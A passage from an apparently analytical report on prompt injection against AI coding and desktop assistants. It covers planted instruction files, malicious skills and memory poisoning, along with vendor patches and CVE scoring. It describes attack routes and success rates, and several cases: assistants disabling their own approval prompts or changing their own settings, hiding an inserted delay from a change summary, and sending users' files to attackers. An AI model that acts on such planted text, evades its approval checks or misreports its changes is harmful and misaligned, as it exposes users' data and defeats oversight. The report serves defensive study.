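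This is the strongest result so far for separation inside a model, but the gates are not a hard barrier. Each one multiplies attention by a number between 0 and 1 that never quite reaches 0, so untrusted text still influences control decisions to some extent. Attackers with full access to the model's weights could still reach a 50% success rate by using about three times as much computation as they needed against the undefended model. The gates also reduced Llama's task completion rate from 34% to 18% on AgentDyn, one of four benchmarks of tool use. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked to flag suspicious e-mails, its detection rate for injections fell from 11% to 3%.

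ASIDE did much worse in the same comparison. Shilov and colleagues tried several ways of adapting it to GPT-OSS-20B, and even the best version could hardly make a usable tool call. It completed 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step work, and almost none on the other three benchmarks. ASIDE's original tests covered only single exchanges, so its good results there do not carry over to an assistant that makes a long series of tool calls.

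Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not settle which text to trust. Shilov and colleagues note that their method does not settle this, and that some tasks, such as installing a software package, require the assistant to follow outside instructions. Agent Skills, which are folders of written instructions that teach an assistant a new task, are an extreme case. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the format has no boundary between instructions and data.

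### The dispute over the SQL comparison

David C warns against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, but Narisetty and colleagues group it with the classic injection flaws. In their view, the same failure recurs wherever one channel carries both control and data with no structural boundary between them. They list a fix for each older flaw, but list the fix for prompt injection as "open".

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. David C accepts that the older flaws have a common cause and that prompt injection looks at first like another example. Narisetty and colleagues accept that natural language has no grammar of the kind that makes parameterised queries possible. The two sides differ mainly over how the comparison will affect developers. Narisetty and colleagues hope it will lead developers to look for structural defences, while David C fears it will lead them to wrongly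 expect a complete fix.

The login query and the supplier quote both go wrong because someone else's text arrives in the same stream as the instructions. But David C's warning about the remedy is sound. The programmer of the login query had one particular structure in mind. A user who asks an assistant to deal with the morning's e-mail has not specified any such structure, and probably wants some of those e-mails to affect what the assistant does. Even if English had a formal grammar, a parser could not enforce a boundary between instructions and data that the user has not defined.

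Experiments with forged markers and attention gates show that language models learn to distinguish instructions from data, and that better design can strengthen this distinction, but the models do not enforce it. David C therefore overstates the problem in writing that a language model makes no distinction between the two. Narisetty and colleagues' conclusion that separation cannot be enforced inside the model, and so has to come from outside, is true of the models in use today. It is not proven for every possible architecture, since even the inseparability theorem exempts separate encoders and strict attention blocks.

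Narisetty and colleagues also mention an older precedent in telephone networks, which once sent their control tones over the same line as the caller's voice. Callers could forge the tones, so the industry moved the signals to a separate channel. That worked because a telephone exchange can connect a call without understanding the conversation, whereas an assistant has to read a supplier's quote to summarise it.

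## What an assistant's access to local files adds

A successful injection gives an attacker some control over the assistant's tool calls. The resulting harm depends on what the computer lets the assistant do. A chatbot without tools can only produce misleading text. An assistant on a personal computer normally runs under the user's account, so it can open almost everything the user can.

### The confused deputy

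Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of misused authority, set at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable software, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

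SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and carried authority from each. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission applied to which file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users sometimes had good reason to write to other directories, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission, so a reviewer who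 looked only at that code would have found nothing wrong.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer a more general solution called a capability, which is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The user hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user who has no right to change BILL has no capability for it to hand over, so the compiler does not need to check anything.

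### Why the cure only partly transfers

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix a classic confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model. He advises them to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

Tymshare's first fix would not work for the supplier quotes. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the user's authority to that line. An assistant has one general routine for opening files, and the model chooses the file after reading the owner's request and the third quote together. The resulting tool call does not record that the quote prompted it, so the program cannot switch to the supplier's authority for the tax file and back to the owner's for the fourth quote.

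Capabilities do better, because the owner could give the assistant capabilities for only the four quotes and the summary. The assistant then couldn't open the tax file, however confused the model became. The third quote could still lead the model to misstate a competitor's price, because the owner authorised the assistant to write the summary. Many requests also need wider access, and a capability gives less protection the more files it covers. To find last year's insurance letter, for example, an assistant has to look through files that the user can't list in advance.

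Most desktop programs do not work with such narrow grants. Hardy observes that people who run a program yield their authority to it, which is also what makes Trojan horses possible. When the assistant opens the tax file, the operating system checks whether the account the program runs under may open it. The check passes because the assistant runs under the file owner's account. The request would look the same if the owner had asked for help with a tax return.

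### The roles a local file can play

The third quote involves an ordinary document, but other files on the computer can influence an assistant more directly and for longer. The table describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, treats these files. A session is one continuous run of the assistant and starts with a fresh context.

| Role of the file | Who can write it | Does the assistant have to choose to read it? | How long its influence lasts |
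|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as a supplier quote | Anyone who can get a document to the user | Yes, usually because the task calls for it | Normally until the session ends |
| Instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The user, colleagues, the author of a downloaded project, or any program with write access to the folder | No | Every session in that folder, until someone edits the file |
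| Skill, a packaged set of instructions | Usually an outside developer | Only for the full instructions; the name and description load automatically | Every session while it stays installed |
| Memory | The assistant, and the user by hand | Only for the details; an index loads automatically | Until the user or the assistant deletes it |
| Settings | The user, an employer, a project's authors, or the assistant's own software | No, because ordinary software reads them | Until someone changes them |

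Instruction files are valuable to an attacker because they load without the model choosing to open them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts by loading the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and every folder above it. It loads one from a subfolder when the assistant opens another file there, so a request to summarise one document in a downloaded folder can bring in instructions from the same download. CLAUDE.md enters the context as a user message, so the role markers that distinguish a quote from the user's request don't distinguish a stranger's CLAUDE.md from that request. If the user shortens a long conversation, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk.

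Codex also reads instructions from project files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that files closer to the current folder override earlier guidance because they come later in the prompt. An AGENTS.md in a subfolder of someone else's project can therefore override the guidance a developer wrote for all projects.

Skills can contain scripts as well as written instructions. Li and colleagues describe three stages of loading. The assistant first loads the name and description of every installed skill, then reads the full instructions of any skill the model judges relevant, and finally opens further files or runs scripts as those instructions require. When the assistant runs a script directly, only the script's output enters the context, so the code may never reach the model.

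Li and colleagues also point out that users approve a skill once, based on its description and whatever they read at the time. That approval then covers all later sessions and any action the skill's instructions call for, even if the author changes those instructions. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026) reports that the security firm Noma considers skills resistant to such changes because they are usually static files that users update by hand. This makes a silent change less likely, but the old approval still applies once the user installs the update. A skill with write access could also alter CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and so affect sessions that never use the skill.

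Memory is harder for an outsider to reach, because the attacker must first get the assistant to save something to it. Claude Code's automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. It holds notes on the user's preferences, corrections and ongoing work, and up to 200 lines of its index load at the start of every conversation. Once an attacker's text is saved there, it can still affect the assistant when the original document is no longer involved. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, such as a hostile script in a forum comment.

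Settings differ from the other four roles because ordinary software enforces them, whether or not the model reads or follows them. They determine which commands run without the user's approval and which files the assistant may not open. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md, by contrast, as "context, not enforced configuration". A rule in CLAUDE.md against opening the tax folder is only advice to the model, whereas the same rule in the settings blocks the attempt.

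An assistant that can edit its own settings may be able to remove such limits. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes an injection that got GitHub Copilot to switch off its own approval prompts. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025. Because ordinary software reads the settings, it can also protect them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't apply the permissions in a downloaded project's shared settings until the user marks the folder as trusted, and it ignores a project's settings if they would bypass permission checks altogether.

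### Three conditions for harm

An attacker can use an assistant's access to private files to steal data only if the assistant is also exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison (2025) describes this dangerous combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

The theft of the tax file depends on all three. Without the hidden passage in the third quote, or other text from an attacker, the assistant has no reason to look for the tax file. If the owner keeps the tax file on a different computer, the assistant cannot find it. If the assistant cannot connect to the outside, it can read the file but has no direct way to send it. It might still copy some of the figures into the summary, which the owner might then e-mail to all four suppliers.

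Willison's list is about theft, but an attacker can also do harm by changing files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test on Codex with its internet access turned off. A malicious software library wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left this out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that the attack did not add significantly to the existing risk from a compromised library, which is reasonable because the library was already running code on the machine. Still, the test shows that an assistant can do damage without sending data anywhere.

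For a local assistant, it therefore makes sense to widen the third condition to any way of sending or changing something. The first condition widens to anything valuable the assistant can reach, because an attacker can delete the owner's accounts without reading them.

An assistant with a shell tool often meets two of the conditions before it opens any document, because it has access to the user's files and can run commands. The tools that people install can supply all three. Many of these tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an assistant through a shared protocol. Noma, which sells security products, examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Of the MCP servers that could communicate externally, half also had access to sensitive data and took in untrusted content, according to Help Net Security. A dangerous combination of tools is not yet an attack, but the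 figure suggests that users often acquire all three conditions in one installation.

### When the attacker's text is already in a trusted file

Gadgil and colleagues tested what happens once hostile text has reached a file that the assistant treats as the user's own. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and ran Claude Code and Codex in it, with two models each. They then planted one of three rules:

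- **SSH key:** the instruction file, which loads automatically, contained a rule to add code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers.
- **Package:** a file of coding preferences, which the assistant opens if it seems relevant, contained a rule to install a version of a software package with known vulnerabilities.
- **Credit card:** a file of general behaviour rules contained a rule to recommend one brand of credit card in answers about money.

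The user made a harmless request, either to write a search algorithm or to give advice on everyday spending. The table shows how often the assistant carried out the planted rule in ten trials.

| Model | SSH key | Package | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never added the code that exposes the SSH key, but both usually installed the vulnerable package. Installing a particular version of a package is a normal part of programming, so this rule looked much more like a real preference. Opus refused in only one trial, in which it identified the version as having known flaws.

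GPT-5.2 accepted the package rule but scored 0% because it did not run the installation. In one example it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the installation to the user. The SSH key figures measure how often the assistant wrote code that would print the key on the user's own machine. An attacker would still need a way to collect the key. Because each rule was in a different file, the results cannot separate the effect of the file from the effect of the rule.

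Results from ten trials can also vary a lot by chance. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the experiment as the first part of a longer sequence, Haiku's rate for the SSH key was 60% instead of 80%, and Opus's rate for the package was 70% instead of 90%.

In the longer sequence, an unrelated session followed the first one, and then the user made another request of the original kind. Haiku's rate for the SSH key rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code from the first session, which was now part of the project and made adding the same code again look normal. By then the injection had spread from an instruction file into ordinary content, so deleting the planted rule would not have removed all of it.

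The models that resisted a rule did not always remove it. Opus never followed the SSH key rule, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. GPT-5.2 removed it every time. With the credit card rule, Opus identified a likely injection and asked the user whether to delete it, although the workspace's own rules called for editing such files without asking. Asking first seems sensible, since an assistant that freely rewrites its own instructions gives attackers another opening. But if the user does not respond, the next session starts with the same rule in place, perhaps on a cheaper model that will follow it.

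Combining attacks sometimes helped the defender. When the package attack came first, Opus installed the package in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. When the SSH key attack came first, both rates fell to zero. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the blatant SSH key attack may have made the models more suspicious of other planted text.

The study begins with the rule already in the file. In early attempts, the researchers could not reliably get the assistants to write hostile text from outside content into their own trusted files. This is encouraging, although they did not measure it systematically. They note that people also copy instruction files from public collections, in which case the attacker does not have to get past the assistant.

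### When the attacker writes a skill

With a skill, the user installs outside instructions on purpose, so the model has to work out which of them are harmful.

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on a benchmark of 23 skills and 202 pairings of an injection with a user's task. Some injections were plainly harmful, such as one that would encrypt the user's documents and delete the originals. Whether others were harmful depended on context. For example, a skill for making presentations included an instruction to back up every edited file to an outside server. This would be theft in most settings, but a company that owned the server might want the backups.

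The assistants carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent injections when they had no further guidance. Since the right answer was unclear in these cases, the researchers also tried adding a policy to the developer's instructions, which either approved the action or prohibited it. They report averages for three models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Policy in the developer's instructions | Share of injections carried out | Correct behaviour |
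|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | Unclear |
| Action prohibited | 26% | Never |
| Action approved | 43% | Always |

The prohibition helped, but the models still broke it about a quarter of the time. They also failed to carry out more than half of the actions the policy approved. A model that simply became more cautious would do better on the second row and worse on the third. When the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description, which loads at the start of every session, the models broke the prohibition 44% of the time, up from 26%.

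For the plainly harmful injections, single attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 16% against Opus 4.5 and 68% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The position of the injected line mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 carried out 18% of the injections in single attempts, but on a smaller set, with each line tried in five places in the file, it carried out 39% at least once. An attacker would get the same benefit by publishing many versions of a skill with the line in different places.

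Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate here, but in the *Bad Memory* experiment it added the code that exposes the SSH key in 80% of single sessions. The two studies used different files, wording and goals, so comparing them does not explain the gap. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a model's score on one kind of file as a general measure of its safety. Newer models have replaced many of the models in both studies, and their rates may be quite different.

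Schmotz and colleagues also compared instructions in the skill's text with harmful code in an accompanying script. The scripts succeeded more often. For context-dependent injections, they worked 72% of the time, compared with 54% for text instructions. For plainly harmful injections, the rates were 63% and 54%. In many cases, the model ran the script without checking it. However, defenders can examine scripts with conventional security tools, because scripts are ordinary code.

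### Instructions and code in suspicious skills

Attackers who write skills seem to rely on instructions. Ox Security, a security vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including skills, MCP servers and packages from two large code libraries. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 26% of the skills Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description. None of the flagged skills ran code when the user installed or imported them. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or imported. Of the flagged skills, 44% contained instructions for the assistant to send data out.

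These are one vendor's figures, and they are percentages of components that Ox already considered suspicious, so they do not show how common malicious skills are. The zero is less surprising given that a skill is mostly a folder of text, and any script in it normally runs later, when the assistant uses the skill. A scanner that checks only what happens during installation would miss both the script and the instructions. Sending data out can also be legitimate, as with the backup server.

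*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study for Snyk, another security vendor, reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from major marketplaces, or about one for every 52 skills. A small share of malicious skills can still reach many people. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that collected SSH keys and other credentials from developers' computers and passed 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

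### Whether a local assistant is safer

Often only part of an assistant runs on the user's own computer. Codex and Claude Code normally send the context, including the contents of any files they have read, to a model on a company's servers. Running the model locally as well would improve privacy by stopping this routine transfer, but it would not necessarily make the assistant safe.

Changing where the model runs would not stop an injection, because it would not change who wrote the documents or what the tools can access.

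A local assistant may put more at risk than one that runs online. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, when a developer uses it through Anthropic's online service, but has the user's full privileges under Claude Code on a personal computer. An attacker could probably reach only the files supplied for the task in the sandbox, but on the owner's computer may be able to reach the tax file, saved passwords and years of correspondence. Claude Code now offers modes that restrict access to files and the network, but the user has to turn them on.

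Disconnecting the computer from the internet would protect much better against theft, but the assistant could still delete or alter files while offline. A rule it had saved in an instruction file would also still be there when the owner reconnected.

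## What can be reported and patched

Researchers who find a security flaw normally report it privately to the vendor, which fixes it and tells customers to update. For prompt injection, this process works well when the injected text triggers a bug in the ordinary software around the model, and it can also work when the assistant has a permission it does not need. It is much less useful when the assistant is working as intended on a file that an attacker wrote.

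### Coding errors that injected text can reach

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for connecting language models to tools. Microsoft (2026) describes how its researchers tested the framework by building an assistant that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that word into a line of Python code, then ran the line to filter the list of hotels. An attacker who could influence the model could make it supply a "city" containing code, which the computer running the assistant would execute.

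This is the same mistake as in the login query, except that the hostile value comes from a model instead of a web form. The framework's developers had added a check that rejected code containing certain dangerous names, but the researchers found names an attacker could use that were missing from its list. The public catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2026-26030. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes it by allowing only a short list of harmless expressions and functions, much as Dejector reduced the SQL grammar to the queries an application needed.

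The researchers also found CVE-2026-25592 in the .NET version of Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. Code that the model wrote was supposed to run in an isolated online environment, but a developer had accidentally labelled a file-transfer function as a tool, so the model could use it to write files to the computer outside that environment. Microsoft removed the label and added a check on where the function may save files.

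Neither update prevents prompt injection. An attacker can still make the hotel assistant search for the wrong city or misuse any other tool it has. Updating does not reveal whether someone exploited the flaw earlier, so Microsoft advises customers to check their logs for unexpected programs that the assistant started. It also tells developers to treat every tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

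Claude Code lets users set rules to stop it from opening particular files. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-25724, it did not strictly enforce those rules when it opened a forbidden file through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another file. Terra Security, which found the flaw, explains in *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* that an attacker could exploit it through a downloaded project containing a link to a private file and comments that encourage the assistant to inspect it.

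Terra argues that the vulnerability "operates through meaning", unlike conventional exploits of flaws in code. That describes the comments, not the handling of links, which Anthropic corrected in version 2.1.7. Comments in a project can still lead the assistant to any file the user has not put off limits. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), Anthropic had already fixed a nearly identical flaw in October 2025. Either the first fix missed a case or a later change undid it, and both are common in ordinary software.

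### Permissions that were too wide

A browser can open files on the user's computer as well as web pages. This is normally safe because only the user can tell it to, but Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, let its assistant open local files too. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes an attack that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, text far down in the invitation sent the assistant to the attacker's website. Instructions there led it to search the user's folders, open a file of dummy passwords and send the contents to the attacker. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data.

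Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a patch that blocked the assistant from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Four days later, Zenity reported that writing the address differently got around the block. Perplexity issued a second patch, and on 13 February, 114 days after the original report, Zenity confirmed that it worked.

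Users can still open local files in Comet themselves. The block does not change how the model processes an invitation, so an attacker could target something the assistant can still reach, such as the user's e-mail. Perplexity also made the assistant stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, but Zenity considers this a softer protection than the block.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, had tighter limits. It ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could access only the folders the user had shared and could connect to very few internet addresses. One permitted address belonged to Anthropic's service, which also accepts file uploads. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use this. A user shared a folder of property documents and uploaded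 a document that looked like a skill. Hidden text in that document made the model upload a loan estimate using a key supplied by the attacker, so the file went to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this.

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku. In a different scenario, it also got Opus 4.5, which was known to be more resistant to injection, to upload customer records. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and planned an update to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The company later described the fix in *How we contain Claude across products*. Software inside the virtual machine now checks traffic to Anthropic's service and rejects any request without the machine's own credential.

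Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The software enforcing the limit checked the file's destination, as designed, but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now treats permitting an address as permitting every function available there, so each remaining permitted address needs the same scrutiny. According to OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), the virtual machine also had a separate flaw that let the assistant reach other files on Macs, which Anthropic has since addressed.

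### Intended behaviour

In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported that it had stopped a customer's coding assistant from installing a malicious software package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file got there, but a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems ask the user before running a downloaded program, but they have no such check for a text file that an assistant might obey.

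The file targeted Codex and looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package named in the file. This worked in over 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command.

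Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it. The file contained instructions to make a small settings change, supposedly to use a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests through a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session. Because the files and goals differed, the attack success rates for the two products don't show how much safer one is than the other.

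The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, argue that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an assistant that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. They advise users to read any instruction file they did not write and never to start a coding assistant in Downloads. About half of Forever's customers run one there. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier dans vos téléchargements* reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code from that folder.

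Weizman and Samet are right that no line of code misread the file, but the damage also depended on permissions. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Codex could then change settings that affected every other project. OpenAI could change either rule without changing the model, for example by never trusting Downloads.

Zenity wrote that its attack on Perplexity's Comet browser did not exploit a traditional software vulnerability. The assistant's access to local files was intended behaviour, but Perplexity decided that it should not have that access and patched the browser. Whether a vendor can patch intended behaviour depends partly on which abilities it is willing to remove.

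### CVE records, weakness classes and severity scores

A CVE record identifies a product and the versions that contain a flaw, so Semantic Kernel customers can compare the record with the version they have installed. Such a record doesn't suit an assistant that follows a planted instruction file, because there may be no earlier or later version without the problem.

The same difficulty arose with Friendly Fire, an attack that the AI Now Institute demonstrated in July 2026. Researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to check a software library for security problems, and a note in the library led the assistants to run the attacker's program. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked Into Running It* (2026) lists the tested versions but warns readers not to treat them as a range of vulnerable versions.

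CVE records also classify flaws using MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE has a class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", but the records for the two cases above list other classes. The Semantic Kernel record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), lists code injection. The Claude Code record, MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), lists symbolic link following and improper authorisation.

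These classes accurately describe what the programmers had to repair. But anyone counting prompt injection cases by searching for CWE-1427 would miss both flaws, which may help explain why OWASP found so few recorded incidents. The name of CWE-1427 is also a little misleading, because software cannot neutralise ordinary English as it can SQL input.

Severity scores usually follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The Semantic Kernel flaw scores 10 in MITRE's record and 9.9 in *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) by CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team. The difference is trivial because both scores start from the same ratings. A flaw can score high without attackers using it. The day after the record appeared, CISA added that it knew of no exploitation of this one.

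The scores for the Claude Code flaw differ much more. It scores 2.3 in Genevois Informatique's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry, and 7.5 in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25724*. The scores are based on different versions of CVSS and different assumptions about harm. The lower score reflects a limited effect on the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. The higher one reflects a serious loss of secrecy and no other effect, which seems a better description of a flaw that exposes forbidden files. But the actual harm depends on which files the assistant can reach, which a general score can't account for.

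CVSS also has no good way to represent an attack that works only some of the time. Version 3.1 rates an attack's complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, but does not specify a success rate. Version 4.0 adds a rating for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control and may need several attempts. This rating has only two values, so it cannot distinguish an injected text that works half the time from one that works once in a thousand attempts.

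### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

Vendors also disagree about which reports deserve a fix. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex and Claude Desktop* (2026) describes another Forever Security study that led to some of these disagreements. In three of the five products, a user who clicked a link to a file in a malicious project could expose every file on the computer. The table compares the vendors' responses with those in earlier cases.

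| Vendor | Reported problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user agreed to trust the folder | Accepted and fixed |
| Anthropic | Claude could upload files to an attacker's account, in the chat service that preceded Cowork | Closed within an hour as a model safety issue; accepted as in scope five days after the report |
| Perplexity | Comet's assistant could read local files | Accepted as critical and fixed |
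| OpenAI | A compromised software library could plant an AGENTS.md file | Acknowledged, but judged to add no significant risk |
| Anthropic | A local file could read the rest of the disk through Claude Desktop's browser | Declined Forever's report; accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day |
| Microsoft | The same problem in the code editor VS Code | Declined; no fix by 29 October 2026 |
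| OpenAI | The same problem in Codex | No reply to Forever and no fix by 29 October 2026 |
| Cursor | A web page could hide a command behind a harmless-looking button | Fixed in three weeks, without a reply to Forever |

Several of these decisions depend on the prompt that asks whether the user trusts a folder. Anthropic accepted three reports about code that ran before users had answered the prompt, and changed Claude Code to wait for their answer. Forever reported attacks that worked after the user had agreed, but Anthropic and Microsoft declined those reports, citing the prompt.

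This rule makes some sense, because software projects routinely run their own code on a developer's machine and no vendor can make every project safe. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its reply to NVIDIA about the planted AGENTS.md. But agreeing to work in a folder does not mean agreeing to let a file in it read the entire disk. Weizman says everyone clicks "Trust" because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder. Anthropic's data supports this concern, though it covers a different kind of prompt. Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests for permission to take an action.

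The response to the upload problem shows why the classification matters. Johann Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. In *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, he argues that it was a security vulnerability because the default network settings allowed the theft. Anthropic accepted that such reports were in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. But the weakness was still there in January, when Cowork gave the assistant access to folders on users' computers.

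### Testing a fix when an attack works only sometimes

Testers can check for some of these flaws without using the model. They can call Semantic Kernel's search function with a malicious value for the city, or check whether Claude Code's file software opens a forbidden file through a link. The software should return the same result each time, so developers can reproduce the flaw and repeat the test on later versions. They still have to test the right cases. For example, Perplexity's first patch blocked the address in Zenity's report but missed a variant.

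Testing the file that redirected Claude Code's traffic includes testing how the model responds to it. A text that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, and a vendor's reviewer might then conclude that the report is wrong. Rehberger had a similar problem with his own attack, which worked on the first try and then failed for a long time until he changed the text.

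It is also hard to tell whether a change has solved the problem. Suppose the text worked half the time before an update, and a developer then tries it ten times without success. If the success rate were still 50%, this would happen only about once in a thousand such tests, so the update almost certainly helped. But if the rate were now 5%, ten failures in a row would happen 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row.

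Even then, the result would apply only to that text and that model, whereas a test of the parameterised login query also gives assurance about other inputs. Zenity refined its calendar invitation on accounts it controlled until the attack worked reliably with many different user requests. A real attacker could prepare the same way against an updated assistant, then send the victim only the best version.

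For prompt injection, a regression test, which developers repeat to check that an old flaw has not returned, has to measure a success rate over many attempts. The vendor also has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, which can happen on its servers without an update on the user's computer. "Fixed in version 2.1.7" clearly describes a change to Claude Code's handling of links. A report on how a model responds to injected text is more accurate if it gives the success rate, the attacks tested and the model used.

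### Vulnerability or standing property

The best argument for treating prompt injection as a vulnerability is that reports have led vendors to close routes to theft. Perplexity blocked access to local files after Zenity's report, and Anthropic closed the upload route after outside researchers demonstrated it. A formal report also gives the vendor a deadline, since researchers usually publish after an agreed period. If vendors could dismiss every case as normal model behaviour, users would have to protect themselves from dangers that the vendor could remove. PromptArmor objected to making users responsible in this way when Anthropic advised Cowork's users, many of whom are not programmers, to watch for suspicious actions.

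Others see prompt injection as a lasting property of these products, because closing one route leaves the model just as easy to mislead. In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*, Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, calls this "a structural property of how these agents work". According to The Hacker News, AI Now's researchers wrote the Friendly Fire text to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also fooled GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without changes. Sometimes a newer model ran the program even after noticing that it did not match its supposed source code. Anthropic had issued three patches in the previous six months for attacks through configuration files, but Friendly Fire avoided them by using an ordinary text file.

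The attack shows that switching to a newer model was not a dependable remedy. It does not prove AI Now's stronger claim that no model update could fix the problem, because success against four models is weak evidence of how a fifth might behave. The attack also worked only in optional modes that let the assistant run commands without asking the user each time. A vendor could make those modes safer by preventing the assistant from running programs from the code under review, even if the model remained just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

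An internal exercise at Anthropic is better evidence that some of the risk will persist. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user, and that a human contractor would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

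It makes sense to report and patch each route by which a misled model can do damage, while treating the model's tendency to be misled as a lasting risk. In the supplier quotes example, whether the theft of the owner's tax file counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the assistant had permission to do. If the owner had blocked access to the file and the assistant opened it anyway, the vendor would have a flaw to fix. The theft might not count if the assistant was allowed to open the file and send it anywhere.

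## Training models to resist injection, and how often attacks still succeed

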